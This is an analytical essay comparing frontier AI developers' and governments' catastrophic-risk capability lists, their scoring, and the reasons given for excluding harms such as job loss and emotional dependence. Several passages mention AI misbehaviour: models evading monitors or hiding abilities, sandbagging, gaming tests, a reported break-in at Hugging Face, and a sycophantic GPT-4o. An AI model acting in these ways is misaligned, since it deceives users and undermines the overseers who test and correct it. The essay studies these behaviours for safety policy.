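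The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does give labour markets and human autonomy their own sections, but not concentrated power. It groups the two sections under "systemic risks". The report uses this term for risks from the widespread use of AI across society, while the EU uses it in a different sense. The 2026 edition kept labour markets and autonomy even though it dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on emerging risks. But the report makes no policy recommendations, and no company has to act on it.

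Companies mostly study these subjects through research programmes. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they involve. The index shows what people use Claude for and whether they hand over whole tasks or work through them with it. It can't show whether a user's colleague lost a job, and no result from it would delay a release.

### Governments or developers?

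Shah and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving structural risks out of a developer's safety plan. Each risk may need its own approach, and many require new norms or institutions that a company can't create. They add that technical work can still help, for example by giving governments ways to regulate how models behave. Chin similarly expects much of the work on gradual loss of control to happen after a model leaves the developer, and to concern how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

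This division makes sense for lost work. An AI company can't set unemployment benefits or redesign the tax system, and if it refused to sell to employers who cut staff, a competitor would probably take the business. Governments don't have an easy solution either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds mixed results for retraining, the remedy people propose most often.

The argument is much weaker for seizures of power. A developer decides which staff can use its strongest models without restrictions, who may change their training, and whether outsiders can look for hidden loyalties. Leaving the problem to governments would also be a mistake because a government might be the one seizing power.

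Responsibility for gradual disempowerment is more divided between governments and developers. Ministries decide how much of their own work to automate, and legislators can require them to keep enough trained staff to overrule the AI systems. But developers hold most of the records of how people use AI, which they could share without first setting a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies limited access to such data as an obstacle to independent research.

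## What the lists share and how companies justify what they exclude

Nearly every capability list names biological weapons, but none of the leading companies' lists names job losses, emotional dependence or seizures of power. The lists differ on other dangers more than their similar headings suggest. Each date in the table marks when a danger was added to a list, demoted or removed.

| Document | Chemical and biological weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research | Autonomy or loss of control | Manipulation |
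|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine capabilities | May 2023 | May 2023, under weapons in general | May 2023 | May 2023 | May 2023 | May 2023 |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Radiological only, July 2023 | July 2023 | No | Self-copying, July 2023 | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | No | October 2023 | No |
| Anthropic | September 2023, under catastrophic misuse | By March 2025; removed February 2026 | Under assessment in 2025; dropped February 2026 | October 2024 | Replication September 2023, demoted October 2024; sabotage February 2026 | No |
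| OpenAI | December 2023 | December 2023; research category April 2025 | December 2023 | December 2023, under autonomy; own category April 2025 | December 2023; research categories April 2025 | December 2023; removed April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Biological May 2024; chemical February 2025 | February 2025 | May 2024 | May 2024 | Autonomy May 2024; deceptive models February 2025 | September 2025 |
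| Meta | 2025 | No | 2025 | April 2026, under loss of control | April 2026 | Scams only, under cyber |
| xAI | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | No separate entry | 2025 | June 2026 |
| European code of practice | July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025, under loss of control | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| California, then New York | September and December 2025 | September and December 2025 | September and December 2025 | No | September and December 2025 | No |
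| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | June 2026 | No | No | No |

Every list includes chemical and biological weapons except the June 2026 order, which covers only cyber capabilities. Cyberattacks appear on almost as many lists. Among the companies in the table, only Anthropic has no current entry for them. In June 2026 it proposed legal duties for developers in four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026), but the version of its own policy that it issued a month later still had no cyber threshold.

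The entries on autonomy and loss of control have less in common. Anthropic's threshold covers sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily. California's definition covers a model that evades control and contributes to a disaster. OpenAI keeps most of the subject in research categories, which have no thresholds. Two companies can therefore both say they cover loss of control while preparing for different events.

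The lists' agreement on which dangers to include is also less convincing than it would be if their authors had worked separately. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework for its criteria, xAI took its wording on manipulation from the European code, and New York adopted California's definition.

### Where the nine capabilities went

Many company lists still have separate headings for cyber-offense, weapons acquisition and AI development. Cyber-offense has changed least, while weapons acquisition has narrowed. The 2023 weapons entry covered weapons of any kind, but several companies now list only chemical and biological ones.

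AI development has gained the most importance on these lists. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends its highest level of security for a model that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. It recommends considerably less security for models that could help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Google reasons that someone who stole an automated AI researcher, and had enough computing power, could use it to reach capabilities far beyond the others on its list.

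Companies disagree most openly about persuasion and manipulation. Google DeepMind and xAI list it, OpenAI removed it, and Anthropic has never set a threshold for it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, has no heading for it, but its cybersecurity category includes a scenario most people would call manipulation, in which AI invents personalities for scams, grooms victims and launders their money.

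Companies have mostly merged deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation into the category of loss of control. Google has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without extra protections. Meta looks for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. OpenAI studies such behaviour in its research categories for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, and has a separate category for replication. In METR's survey of twelve companies, only Magic, which builds coding models, has a main heading for models that copy themselves.

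Merging these abilities into one entry is reasonable because each is dangerous mainly in combination with the others. A model that can copy itself but can't hide the fact, for example, is easier to stop. But a company with a single entry can test deception thoroughly, say little about self-copying, and still appear to have covered the subject.

Long-horizon planning remains on OpenAI's list as long-range autonomy, one of the research categories. Political strategy has disappeared, and none of the twelve companies in METR's survey has a heading for it.

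The European code includes more of the nine. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the code's list of 13 capabilities that companies should consider as possible sources of risk. The list includes deception, self-replication, automated AI research and "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". A company has to consider these capabilities when it assesses a model, but the code requires it to set risk levels only for the larger dangers they might lead to.

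### Twelve frameworks scored against 65 criteria

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

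The study used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion for not mentioning the subject, 50 percent for a decent but incomplete account and 100 percent for an exemplary one. One or two researchers gave the first scores and others checked them for consistency. The study publishes a reason for each of the 780 scores, so companies can identify exactly where they disagree.

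The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 and Cohere last with 8. For identifying risks, the median was 16 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 32. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four areas of risk, chosen from much the same group: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Most gave no reason for including some of these and leaving out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10 percent for explaining what they had excluded.

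Every company scored 0 or 10 percent for having a process to find new areas of risk. Amazon and G42 came closest, by suggesting that testers might find new dangers while looking for something else, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". The lack of such a process is a more serious weakness than the low averages, because a short list is easier to defend if somebody has the job of finding what it misses, and none of the companies clearly assigned that job in the twelve documents.

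Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their written commitments rather than their practices. Anthropic, for example, had described open-ended testing for unknown problems in 2022, but it got no credit because its framework didn't mention the practice. A company could also get credit for a commitment it didn't keep. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The scores also don't distinguish good processes from bad ones, since they mainly reflect whether a company has committed to having a process.

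The standard is deliberately demanding. It comes from an earlier proposal to apply to AI the methods that industries such as aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop. But the difficulty of the standard can't fully explain the low scores, because a framework that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 47 percent for identifying risks, almost three times the median.

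The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Small differences in rank call for caution anyway, because Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

Some of the documents have changed since the study, which covers Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite and predates Meta's new framework. Meta now promises periodic workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, followed by new tests for any they find. It says it will draw on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. Google now says it continues to assess whether other areas of severe risk exist, but it describes no comparable procedure. Meta's promise would probably score higher than 10 percent, although a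 newly found danger must still meet the company's criteria before it joins the list.

The twelve companies are also only part of the industry. Six others that made the Seoul promise, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published a framework by the time of the study. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

### Cohere, NVIDIA and Meta

Among the smaller or less prominent developers, Microsoft and Amazon have conventional lists of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and Microsoft adds other forms of autonomy. G42 lists only biological threats and cyberattacks. Naver, a South Korean company, has two broad headings, misuse and loss of control.

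Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, rejected the usual approach. Its framework focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" and leaves out autonomy, self-replication, and radiological and nuclear weapons (Cohere, 2025). The company argues that research on such dangers often lacks a clear threat model or a reliable method. It also argues that studies of biological risk looked at access to information but not at the other steps needed to produce a weapon, and didn't systematically compare AI with the internet.

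This was a fair description of much of the evidence in February 2025, when Cohere published the framework. Researchers have since run the controlled comparisons that Cohere said were missing, and the results were mixed for laboratory work and clearer for planning. Better studies won't fix another weakness in Cohere's reasoning, which is that a company that waits until it can observe a catastrophic risk may get no good evidence of it before the catastrophe happens.

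Cohere's examples of harm are very different from those on the other lists. In one, a manager uses AI to summarise job applications and the summaries disadvantage some groups. Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of this harm as high. Other examples are insecure code, malware and stories that sexualise children. Cohere considers the last very severe but unlikely among its customers, because businesses usually control how their staff use such tools. It adds that the same model in a public chatbot would present different risks.

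Cohere will release a model if tests show no significant decline in safety or performance from the previous version. This rule is clear for bias or insecure code, which Cohere already tests for, but it would offer little protection against a new danger. A model that had become much better at explaining how to grow a pathogen would pass unless Cohere had tested for that.

NVIDIA combines the two approaches. According to METR, NVIDIA's framework names cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and "unlawful discrimination at-scale". The company scores hazards by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues could not find a connection between these scores and particular scenarios of harm.

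NVIDIA's list shows that one document can cover both discrimination and biological weapons, but inclusion seems to mean less there than in most of the other frameworks. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The exceptions were Naver and the two companies that name discrimination, Cohere and NVIDIA. No measured level of bias would automatically trigger stronger safeguards at Cohere or NVIDIA.

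Meta started with one of the shortest lists, covering only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 it added loss of control, with an unusual test. It looks for a failure of either the ability to understand a model before release or the ability to monitor it afterwards, instead of trying to describe the eventual catastrophe. It assumes that either failure would lead to severe harm sooner or later.

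The approach makes sense, because many different accidents could begin with the same broken safeguard. It also relaxes Meta's rule that each catastrophic outcome must have an identifiable causal path. Meta could treat some slower harms the same way, for instance by measuring whether heavy users of a chatbot still turn to other people for help, without first proving how much damage isolation will do.

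### The Frontier Model Forum's defence of short lists

The industry's fullest argument for short lists comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In its June 2025 report on risk taxonomies, it describes four features of a risk that belongs in a safety framework:

- **Heightened marginal risk:** the model adds danger that existing tools, such as search engines, do not.
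- **Severity and scale:** the result could be severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility:** the harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to reverse once it starts.

The Forum argues that correcting a product after it fails isn't enough when the first failure could kill thousands of people with little warning. Other fields also treat such dangers separately. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, reserves its catastrophic category for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cause tens of billions of pounds of damage.

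Another argument for keeping the list short is that a rule is easier to take seriously when it applies to only three or four dangers. If a company had to consider halting a release over every possible harm, it would either release very little or get used to overriding its own rule.

The four features the Forum lists don't include measurability, although OpenAI makes it a condition and Meta asks for scenarios that it can simulate. The features are therefore less restrictive than the criteria some of the Forum's members use.

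The Forum's criteria may even be broad enough to include gradual disempowerment. Advanced AI would add to the danger, the harm could be enormous, and people might be unable to reverse it. The remaining criterion is credibility. The evidence is thin, but the Forum accepts unlikely paths and acknowledges that developers have limited evidence for the dangers they already list. It includes threats from autonomous AI even though it describes them as "entirely novel" and without established methods of assessment.

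Including autonomy on thin evidence now looks wise, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about a year after the report appeared. The Forum could answer that developers could at least examine autonomy in their own models. That is a sensible reason, but it has more to do with what a company can test than with any of the four features.

The Forum also says that governments in many countries recognise the dangers on the lists, whereas culture may shape how people see other harms. That may be true of political bias or offensive speech, but it is much less true of sexual images of children, which governments with very different cultures condemn.

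Meta is more direct about what such criteria exclude. Its four criteria closely match OpenAI's, apart from measurability. The company writes that "some catastrophic harms may not satisfy all four criteria", for instance because they unfold gradually, and leaves those harms to safety processes outside its catastrophic-risk framework.

### Comparing the lists with broader catalogues

The MIT AI Risk Repository started from the six areas of harm in Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 paper. The main lists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI fall largely within one of those areas, malicious use, though manipulation also overlaps with another, harm from human-computer interaction. The lists have no headings for discrimination, leaks of private data, accidental misinformation, or the economic and environmental effects of AI.

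The number of areas a list covers doesn't measure harm, though. One pandemic could kill more people than all the errors in a dozen other categories combined, so a list of extreme dangers should be shorter than a list of everything that can go wrong.

Prandi and colleagues collected 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They had a language model match each question to the capabilities and tendencies in the European code, and checked this method against a sample of 597 questions that experts had labelled.

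On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned hallucination and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. The code's 20 other capabilities and tendencies made up the remaining 7 percent or so. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research without help.

The zeros partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Almost 90 percent of the questions came from two of them, a test of general knowledge and a test of social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and the specialised biosecurity tests that they found OpenAI and Anthropic using. Written questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself. Companies test for that by giving a model tools and a task.

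Even so, the results fit the division of labour that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. Standard benchmarks concentrate on mistakes, and company lists concentrate on weapons, hacking and control. Neither focuses on emotional dependence or lost work, since quizzes and hacking exercises don't show what happens to people who use a model for a year.

Emmerson and colleagues used the MIT repository to choose the benchmarks for their index of the four European risks. They first matched each benchmark to a specific harm, then assigned the harm to one of the four risks. They kept only the benchmarks that seemed to give the clearest evidence.

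Their results also depend on how they combine a model's answers to each question. When they counted the worst answer instead of the average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points, so even a danger that is listed and tested for can look much smaller than it is.

They then asked 21 people to explore the public website that presents the scores. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and not random, but if other readers react the same way, many will take a good grade on four risks to mean that a model is safe in general.

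## Did measurability, precedent and salience shape the lists?

Measurability, precedent and salience each explain only part of what is on the lists. Measurability is the best documented, because OpenAI made it a written condition for listing a capability and the drafters of the European code considered it. Precedent explains government lists better than company lists. Salience explains little unless it means what experts, rather than the public, talk about.

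The record can't show much more than that because there are only about a dozen main lists. Their authors also borrowed from one another, so the lists reflect even fewer independent decisions. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's.

Biological weapons appear on nearly every list, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. They are severe, frightening and familiar to governments, and testers can study them, so we would expect to find them on the lists under any of the explanations. Only a handful of cases fit some explanations but not others. One is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its list even though researchers can measure it.

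OpenAI published its reason for demoting nuclear weapons, though that may not be its whole reason. Anthropic dropped them from its list without explanation, so any account of its motive is an inference.

### Measurability

If list authors favour dangers they can measure, the dangers they list should have usable tests, and the ones they remove should be harder to test than the ones they keep.

Several documented decisions are consistent with the idea that measurability shaped the lists. Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks partly because model evaluation reveals less about them. OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons because nobody could fully study them outside a classified setting. When OpenAI broke up its autonomy category in 2025, it gave its use of different tests as one reason for tracking self-improvement separately.

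Gupta and Reddie describe a similar preference in American export policy. Agencies already controlled exports by setting numerical limits, licensing shipments and auditing infrastructure. Limits on computing power suited that system, whereas an inspector at a port can't see what a buyer intends to do with a model. This helps explain how officials chose which models to regulate, but not which dangers worried them, since the 2023 executive order counted evasion of human control among the dangers even though there was no settled test for it.

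Loss of control is the biggest problem for the hypothesis that measurability shaped the lists. It is on most of them, though nobody can measure how close people are to losing control of an AI system. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled, which the company and its outside reviewers struggled to determine. Some dangers with good tests are also missing, such as bias, which researchers have measured in language models for years. OpenAI dropped persuasion even though experiments can show how far a chatbot shifts opinions. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although a tester can see directly whether a model breaks into a computer.

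A narrower version of the hypothesis fits the lists better. Companies may favour dangers they can look for in a model before release, even if they can't measure the eventual harm. That would explain why the lists include loss of control, since testers can check whether a model hides its abilities or evades a monitor. Emotional dependence and gradual disempowerment are harder to look for because they develop among people and institutions after release.

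Even this version doesn't explain why some lists leave out bias, persuasion and hacking. Companies seem to set thresholds almost only for dangers they can test for, but being able to test for a danger doesn't guarantee that they will set one.

### Precedent

If precedent matters most, weapons and hacking should come first, and dangers that no agency handles should arrive late or never.

Precedent explains the government lists fairly well. Officials gave detailed instructions on biological weapons to departments that already worked on them, and gave no comparable instructions on models that evade control. The Frontier Model Forum reports that AI developers adapted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security, where analysts plan for attackers. Emotional dependence has no attacker, so an analyst who begins by listing terrorists, criminals and hostile states may never reach it.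 The Forum says that analysts can also begin with a model's capabilities and look for accidental harm, so the method doesn't rule out such dangers, though it may make them easier to miss.

Automated AI research is the clearest exception. No treaty or dedicated agency covered it and it had caused no past disaster, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list it, and Google recommends its highest level of security for it. Nuclear weapons have had inspectors and treaties for decades, but two of those three companies took them off their main lists.

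OpenAI's criteria partly limit the influence of precedent, since an outcome must be "net new" to qualify. OpenAI says past experience is an important guide to existing risks, but new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

Discrimination has a long legal history, but officials in Britain and the drafters in Europe gave existing institutions or laws as a reason to leave it off their lists. If a history of regulation can be a reason either to list a danger or to omit it, precedent alone doesn't predict whether a danger will be listed.

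Officials tended to list dangers that security agencies handled, and to leave discrimination and lost jobs to equality law, employment policy and other forums. One defensible reason is that a court can compensate someone who lost a job because of a biased hiring tool, but compensation is little use after a pandemic. The drafters did not give that reason, and it wouldn't explain how the lists treat automated AI research.

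### Salience

Public attention does not reliably predict what companies list. Lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots received wide coverage, and photographs altered by AI to undress people led to investigations in several countries, but no leading company added a severe-risk threshold for either. Legislators responded with separate laws on companion chatbots and undressing tools.

Attention among experts better explains the lists. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its way of choosing risks probably favoured those that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. Documents also show that Anthropic consulted specialists and competitors when it set its priorities, and that the European drafters considered whether major international frameworks already recognised a risk.

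Experts may discuss biological weapons so much because the weapons are so dangerous, which makes it hard to tell whether the discussion itself shaped the lists. To find out, we would need two equally dangerous risks, one much discussed and the other largely ignored. Nobody has found such a pair, and estimates of AI risk are too rough to identify one with confidence.

The American order of June 2026 illustrates the difficulty. It covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities and came two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of such capabilities. Officials may have been reacting to the publicity, or equally to thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which would have been a good reason to act even without press coverage.

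A lack of expert attention does not explain some omissions either. Researchers who worry about extreme AI risks have written in detail about AI-assisted coups and gradual disempowerment, but no leading company has a threshold for either.

### Running four harms through OpenAI's five criteria

Companies say they chose what to list by how severe a harm would be and how hard it would be to reverse. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sorting risks this way lets organisations put the most effort where the possible damage is greatest. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high severity threshold.

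This explanation has strong support. Releasing a pathogen is harder to undo than a bad chatbot update, and Anthropic's stated reason for demoting self-replication was that it was not severe enough.

OpenAI's criteria allow a closer check because they separate severity from the other conditions. The table is an independent reading of the published wording, not OpenAI's own assessment. Each column starts from one specific outcome because the criteria apply to outcomes as well as capabilities.

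| | Help with a biological weapon | Persuasion | Emotional dependence | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome considered** | A novice makes and releases a known pathogen | Private chatbot conversations swing a national election | Heavy users withdraw from other people, and some take their own lives | Institutions stop needing people and stop serving them |
| **Plausible** | Yes | Yes | Yes, though nobody knows how often chatbots cause such deaths | Arguable: there is a described path but little direct evidence |
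| **Measurable** | Yes, using safe stand-ins for the real task | Partly: tests capture changed opinions, not election results | Partly: tests capture a model's answers, not the effect of months of use | No: the harm depends on institutions, which a model's score can't track |
| **Severe** | Yes | No, if nobody dies and nobody can put a price on the damage | Unknown: deaths across all users could reach thousands | Only in the extreme version, where people can't afford food or energy |
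| **Net new** | Yes, if the novice would have failed with the tools of 2021 | Probably, at that scale and cost | Arguable: isolation is old, but a constant artificial companion for millions is not | Yes |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Yes | Arguable: corrections can work, but an election result may stand for years | No: the total builds slowly, and the company can change the model | Yes, if people lose the power to reverse it |
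| **Main reason for exclusion** | None | Severity | Speed and reversibility | Measurability |

Each of the three unlisted harms fails mainly on a different criterion. If OpenAI dropped its measurability rule, it would be more likely to list gradual disempowerment, but it would still exclude emotional dependence because that harm is slow and correctable.

The result for persuasion depends on which outcome we choose. Suppose a propagandist uses chatbots to incite ethnic killings and thousands of people die. That harm is severe and immediate, but radio stations incited mass killings long before 2021, so this version might fail the "net new" test instead.

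Whether emotional dependence meets OpenAI's severity and speed tests depends largely on how we count deaths. A single suicide is sudden and irreversible but falls far short of the severity threshold of thousands. The total across hundreds of millions of users might reach that threshold, but only over months or years. Emotional dependence could therefore pass both tests only if we add the deaths together for severity and count them separately for speed. The more natural reading is to use the same count for both, in which case it fails one of them.

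Gradual disempowerment does better than its name suggests, because a slow harm can still pass OpenAI's last criterion if nobody can undo it.

OpenAI tracks self-improvement despite giving only a vague account of the eventual harm. If it read the plausibility and severity tests as generously for gradual disempowerment as it does for self-improvement, measurability would be the main remaining difference between the two. OpenAI can give a model research tasks and score the results, but it can't test a government's dependence on its citizens that way.

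Severity and irreversibility alone don't explain OpenAI's list, because nuclear weapons clearly meet both criteria and OpenAI still demoted them. Adding measurability explains most of the list, though it is still unclear which criterion persuasion didn't meet. Severity is a reasonable explanation for Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold, but not for its lack of a nuclear one.

The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) questions whether concentrating on catastrophes is the best way to prevent them. It compares an imagined research community that works on all kinds of harm from AI with one that works only on future catastrophes, and argues that the narrower community would probably be less effective, because catastrophic and smaller risks have a lot in common and researchers with broader expertise may find ideas that help with both.

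Two of OpenAI's failures, the Hugging Face break-in and the flattering version of GPT-4o, support this. Only the break-in involved a listed danger, but training had rewarded the wrong behaviour in both cases. Someone who studied the flattering chatbot might have learned something useful about the models that cheated. But this is an argument for broader research, which a company could do while keeping a short list.

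### What happens to the leftover harms

Companies and governments often explain an omission by saying that another policy covers the harm. OpenAI did this for persuasion, British officials for bias, and the European drafters for discrimination. This motive for leaving harms out is better documented than any other except measurability.

OpenAI said that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It cited its place on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording where images and other media came from, and its support for bills on the subject in Florida and California. Such records could help expose a fabricated video of a politician, but they would do nothing about a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, which needs no fabricated media.

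The record elsewhere is mixed. In one outside test, OpenAI's models almost always refused to argue for extreme causes, but X left Grok out of its risk reports under European law.

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) is a sociological study of classifications, from causes of death to race under apartheid, and of what happens to things that fit no category. It argues that every category inevitably favours one point of view and silences another. Leaving things out is therefore not in itself a fault in a capability list, but it matters which harms are left out and whether anyone reconsiders them.

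Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, gives the example of the official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which has 77 groups for jobs "not elsewhere classified". A job goes into one of these groups if too few people do it. Star points out that this rule would put the prime minister in one of them. A similar rule for diseases would put rare cases of bubonic plague in a residual group too.

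Capability lists use almost the opposite rule from a census. They include rare events that could kill thousands of people at once and leave out common harms that affect people one at a time. Each rule suits its purpose, since a census needs large groups and a company deciding whether to stop a release needs to know about disasters. But both rules leave out some things that matter.

Star's history of AIDS shows how a category can also affect what people notice. Early on, investigators associated the disease with gay men, and one of its first names was "gay-related immune deficiency". Cases among health workers and blood transfusion recipients remained a puzzle for several years.

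A similar but far less serious case was the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about it, but the company had no release test that could have supported their concern. A company that doesn't test for a harm collects little evidence about it, and without evidence the harm is unlikely to be added to the list. This helps explain why a list might change slowly even when the people who write it mean well.

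Even a sensible classification leaves things out, so we can't use the sociology of classification to decide whether emotional dependence belongs on a list with biological weapons. But it does give a practical reason to make someone responsible for reviewing what is missing.

### Commercial cost and legal exposure

Persuasion, emotional dependence and job losses are obvious candidates for omission if companies avoid listing dangers that would be expensive to control. The abilities that create these dangers also make a chatbot useful, pleasant to talk to and worth paying for. No company has given cost as its reason for leaving them out, though we wouldn't expect one to.

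Commercial cost may affect particular decisions, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. OpenAI delayed its most valuable new model because of a cyber danger on its list. All three leading companies also listed the automation of AI research, which would be worth a great deal to any of these companies.

Companies might even have a commercial interest in emphasising dramatic dangers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that companies warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to prevent it. A warning that a model could help design a weapon also suggests that the model is very capable, while a warning that it makes people lonely is just bad publicity. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it isn't evidence of what anyone intended.

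There is some testimony that commercial concerns affect research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher at the company said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its disadvantages. Both spoke anonymously, and neither mentioned the capability list. If they are right, the company may have less published evidence on which to base a new entry.

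Competition can also weaken a list without removing anything from it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

The legal explanation is that listing a danger creates a promise, and California can now penalise a large developer for breaking it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, so a cautious lawyer might prefer fewer and vaguer commitments.

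The timing of California's law doesn't fit most of the removals. Anthropic demoted replication in October 2024 and OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, both before the governor signed it. Anthropic's cuts in February 2026 came afterwards, but the law covers nuclear weapons and cyberattacks whether or not a company includes them in its voluntary policy. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size.

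There is clearer evidence that law has lengthened the lists than that it has shortened them. OpenAI put manipulation in the separate document it keeps for regulators, and xAI added manipulation to its list using wording from the European code. Legal exposure may still discourage companies from promising more than the law requires, but no company has given that as a reason for leaving something off its list.

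### Who was in the room

The May 2023 list had 21 authors, and none gave a trade union, a consumer group or a mental health organisation as an affiliation. If the authors' backgrounds shaped the lists, we would expect the lists to reflect the concerns of a fairly small professional community.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied that community in research published in 2024. They argued that its online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions sustain shared moral convictions and methods rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to a summary from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), the community's members work throughout the technology industry, academia and policy organisations, which ensures that they continue to influence the global debate about AI.

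*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two findings from that work: the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and a relatively small group has a large influence on policy. It warns that close networks and a shared vocabulary could lead everyone to think alike.

In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) cites the same research but is less worried. He describes an AI safety community with members from many countries and disciplines, including people who build AI and would lose money if governments restricted it. He also doubts the community's power, since its public call for a pause in AI development did not slow companies down.

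The disagreement is partly about who belongs to the group. Frazier counts almost anyone with serious and specific fears about AI, which makes the group look varied, while Ahmed and colleagues focus on people who share particular ideas and meeting places. A failed call for a pause is also weak evidence about capability lists, because persuading a company to test for something is much easier than persuading it to stop.

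Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study subjects such as fairness and accountability. They found 6,442 relevant papers from 12 research conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped which authors had worked together. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of the papers provided more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields.

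The safety and ethics fields were nearly the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so a shortage of research on bias and other everyday harms can't explain why company lists leave them out. The people who wrote those lists may have known more safety researchers than ethics researchers.

The study is limited evidence for that. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and just over half of the authors in their network matched keywords from both fields. They also left out unpublished papers and did not study who wrote capability lists. Some of the people who wrote the May 2023 list had worked on broader catalogues of harm, so they must have known about the other field.

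Funding connects many of the organisations. Transformer reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. In Fortune (2025), the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimates that a small circle of donors has spent more than $1 billion in total on extreme AI risks. Open Philanthropy denied promoting science-fiction visions of doom.

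Some of that money reached Washington. Lazzaro (2023) describes a Politico investigation that found Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The closest link to an actual list involves RAND, a research institute known for its defence work. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts for Executive Order 14110 and had been particularly involved in the section that included the reporting requirement for powerful models. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged that the institute helped, while a spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks.

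This shows access, but not that the money determined what was on the list. RAND had studied weapons for decades before it received these grants, so it might have recommended the same categories anyway. Open Philanthropy records another $6 million gift to RAND, but it came after July 2024, too late to affect the order. Cruz's letter is also partisan and makes a different complaint. He accused the administration of using vague harms such as misinformation to control speech, so he thought the order covered too much, not too little.

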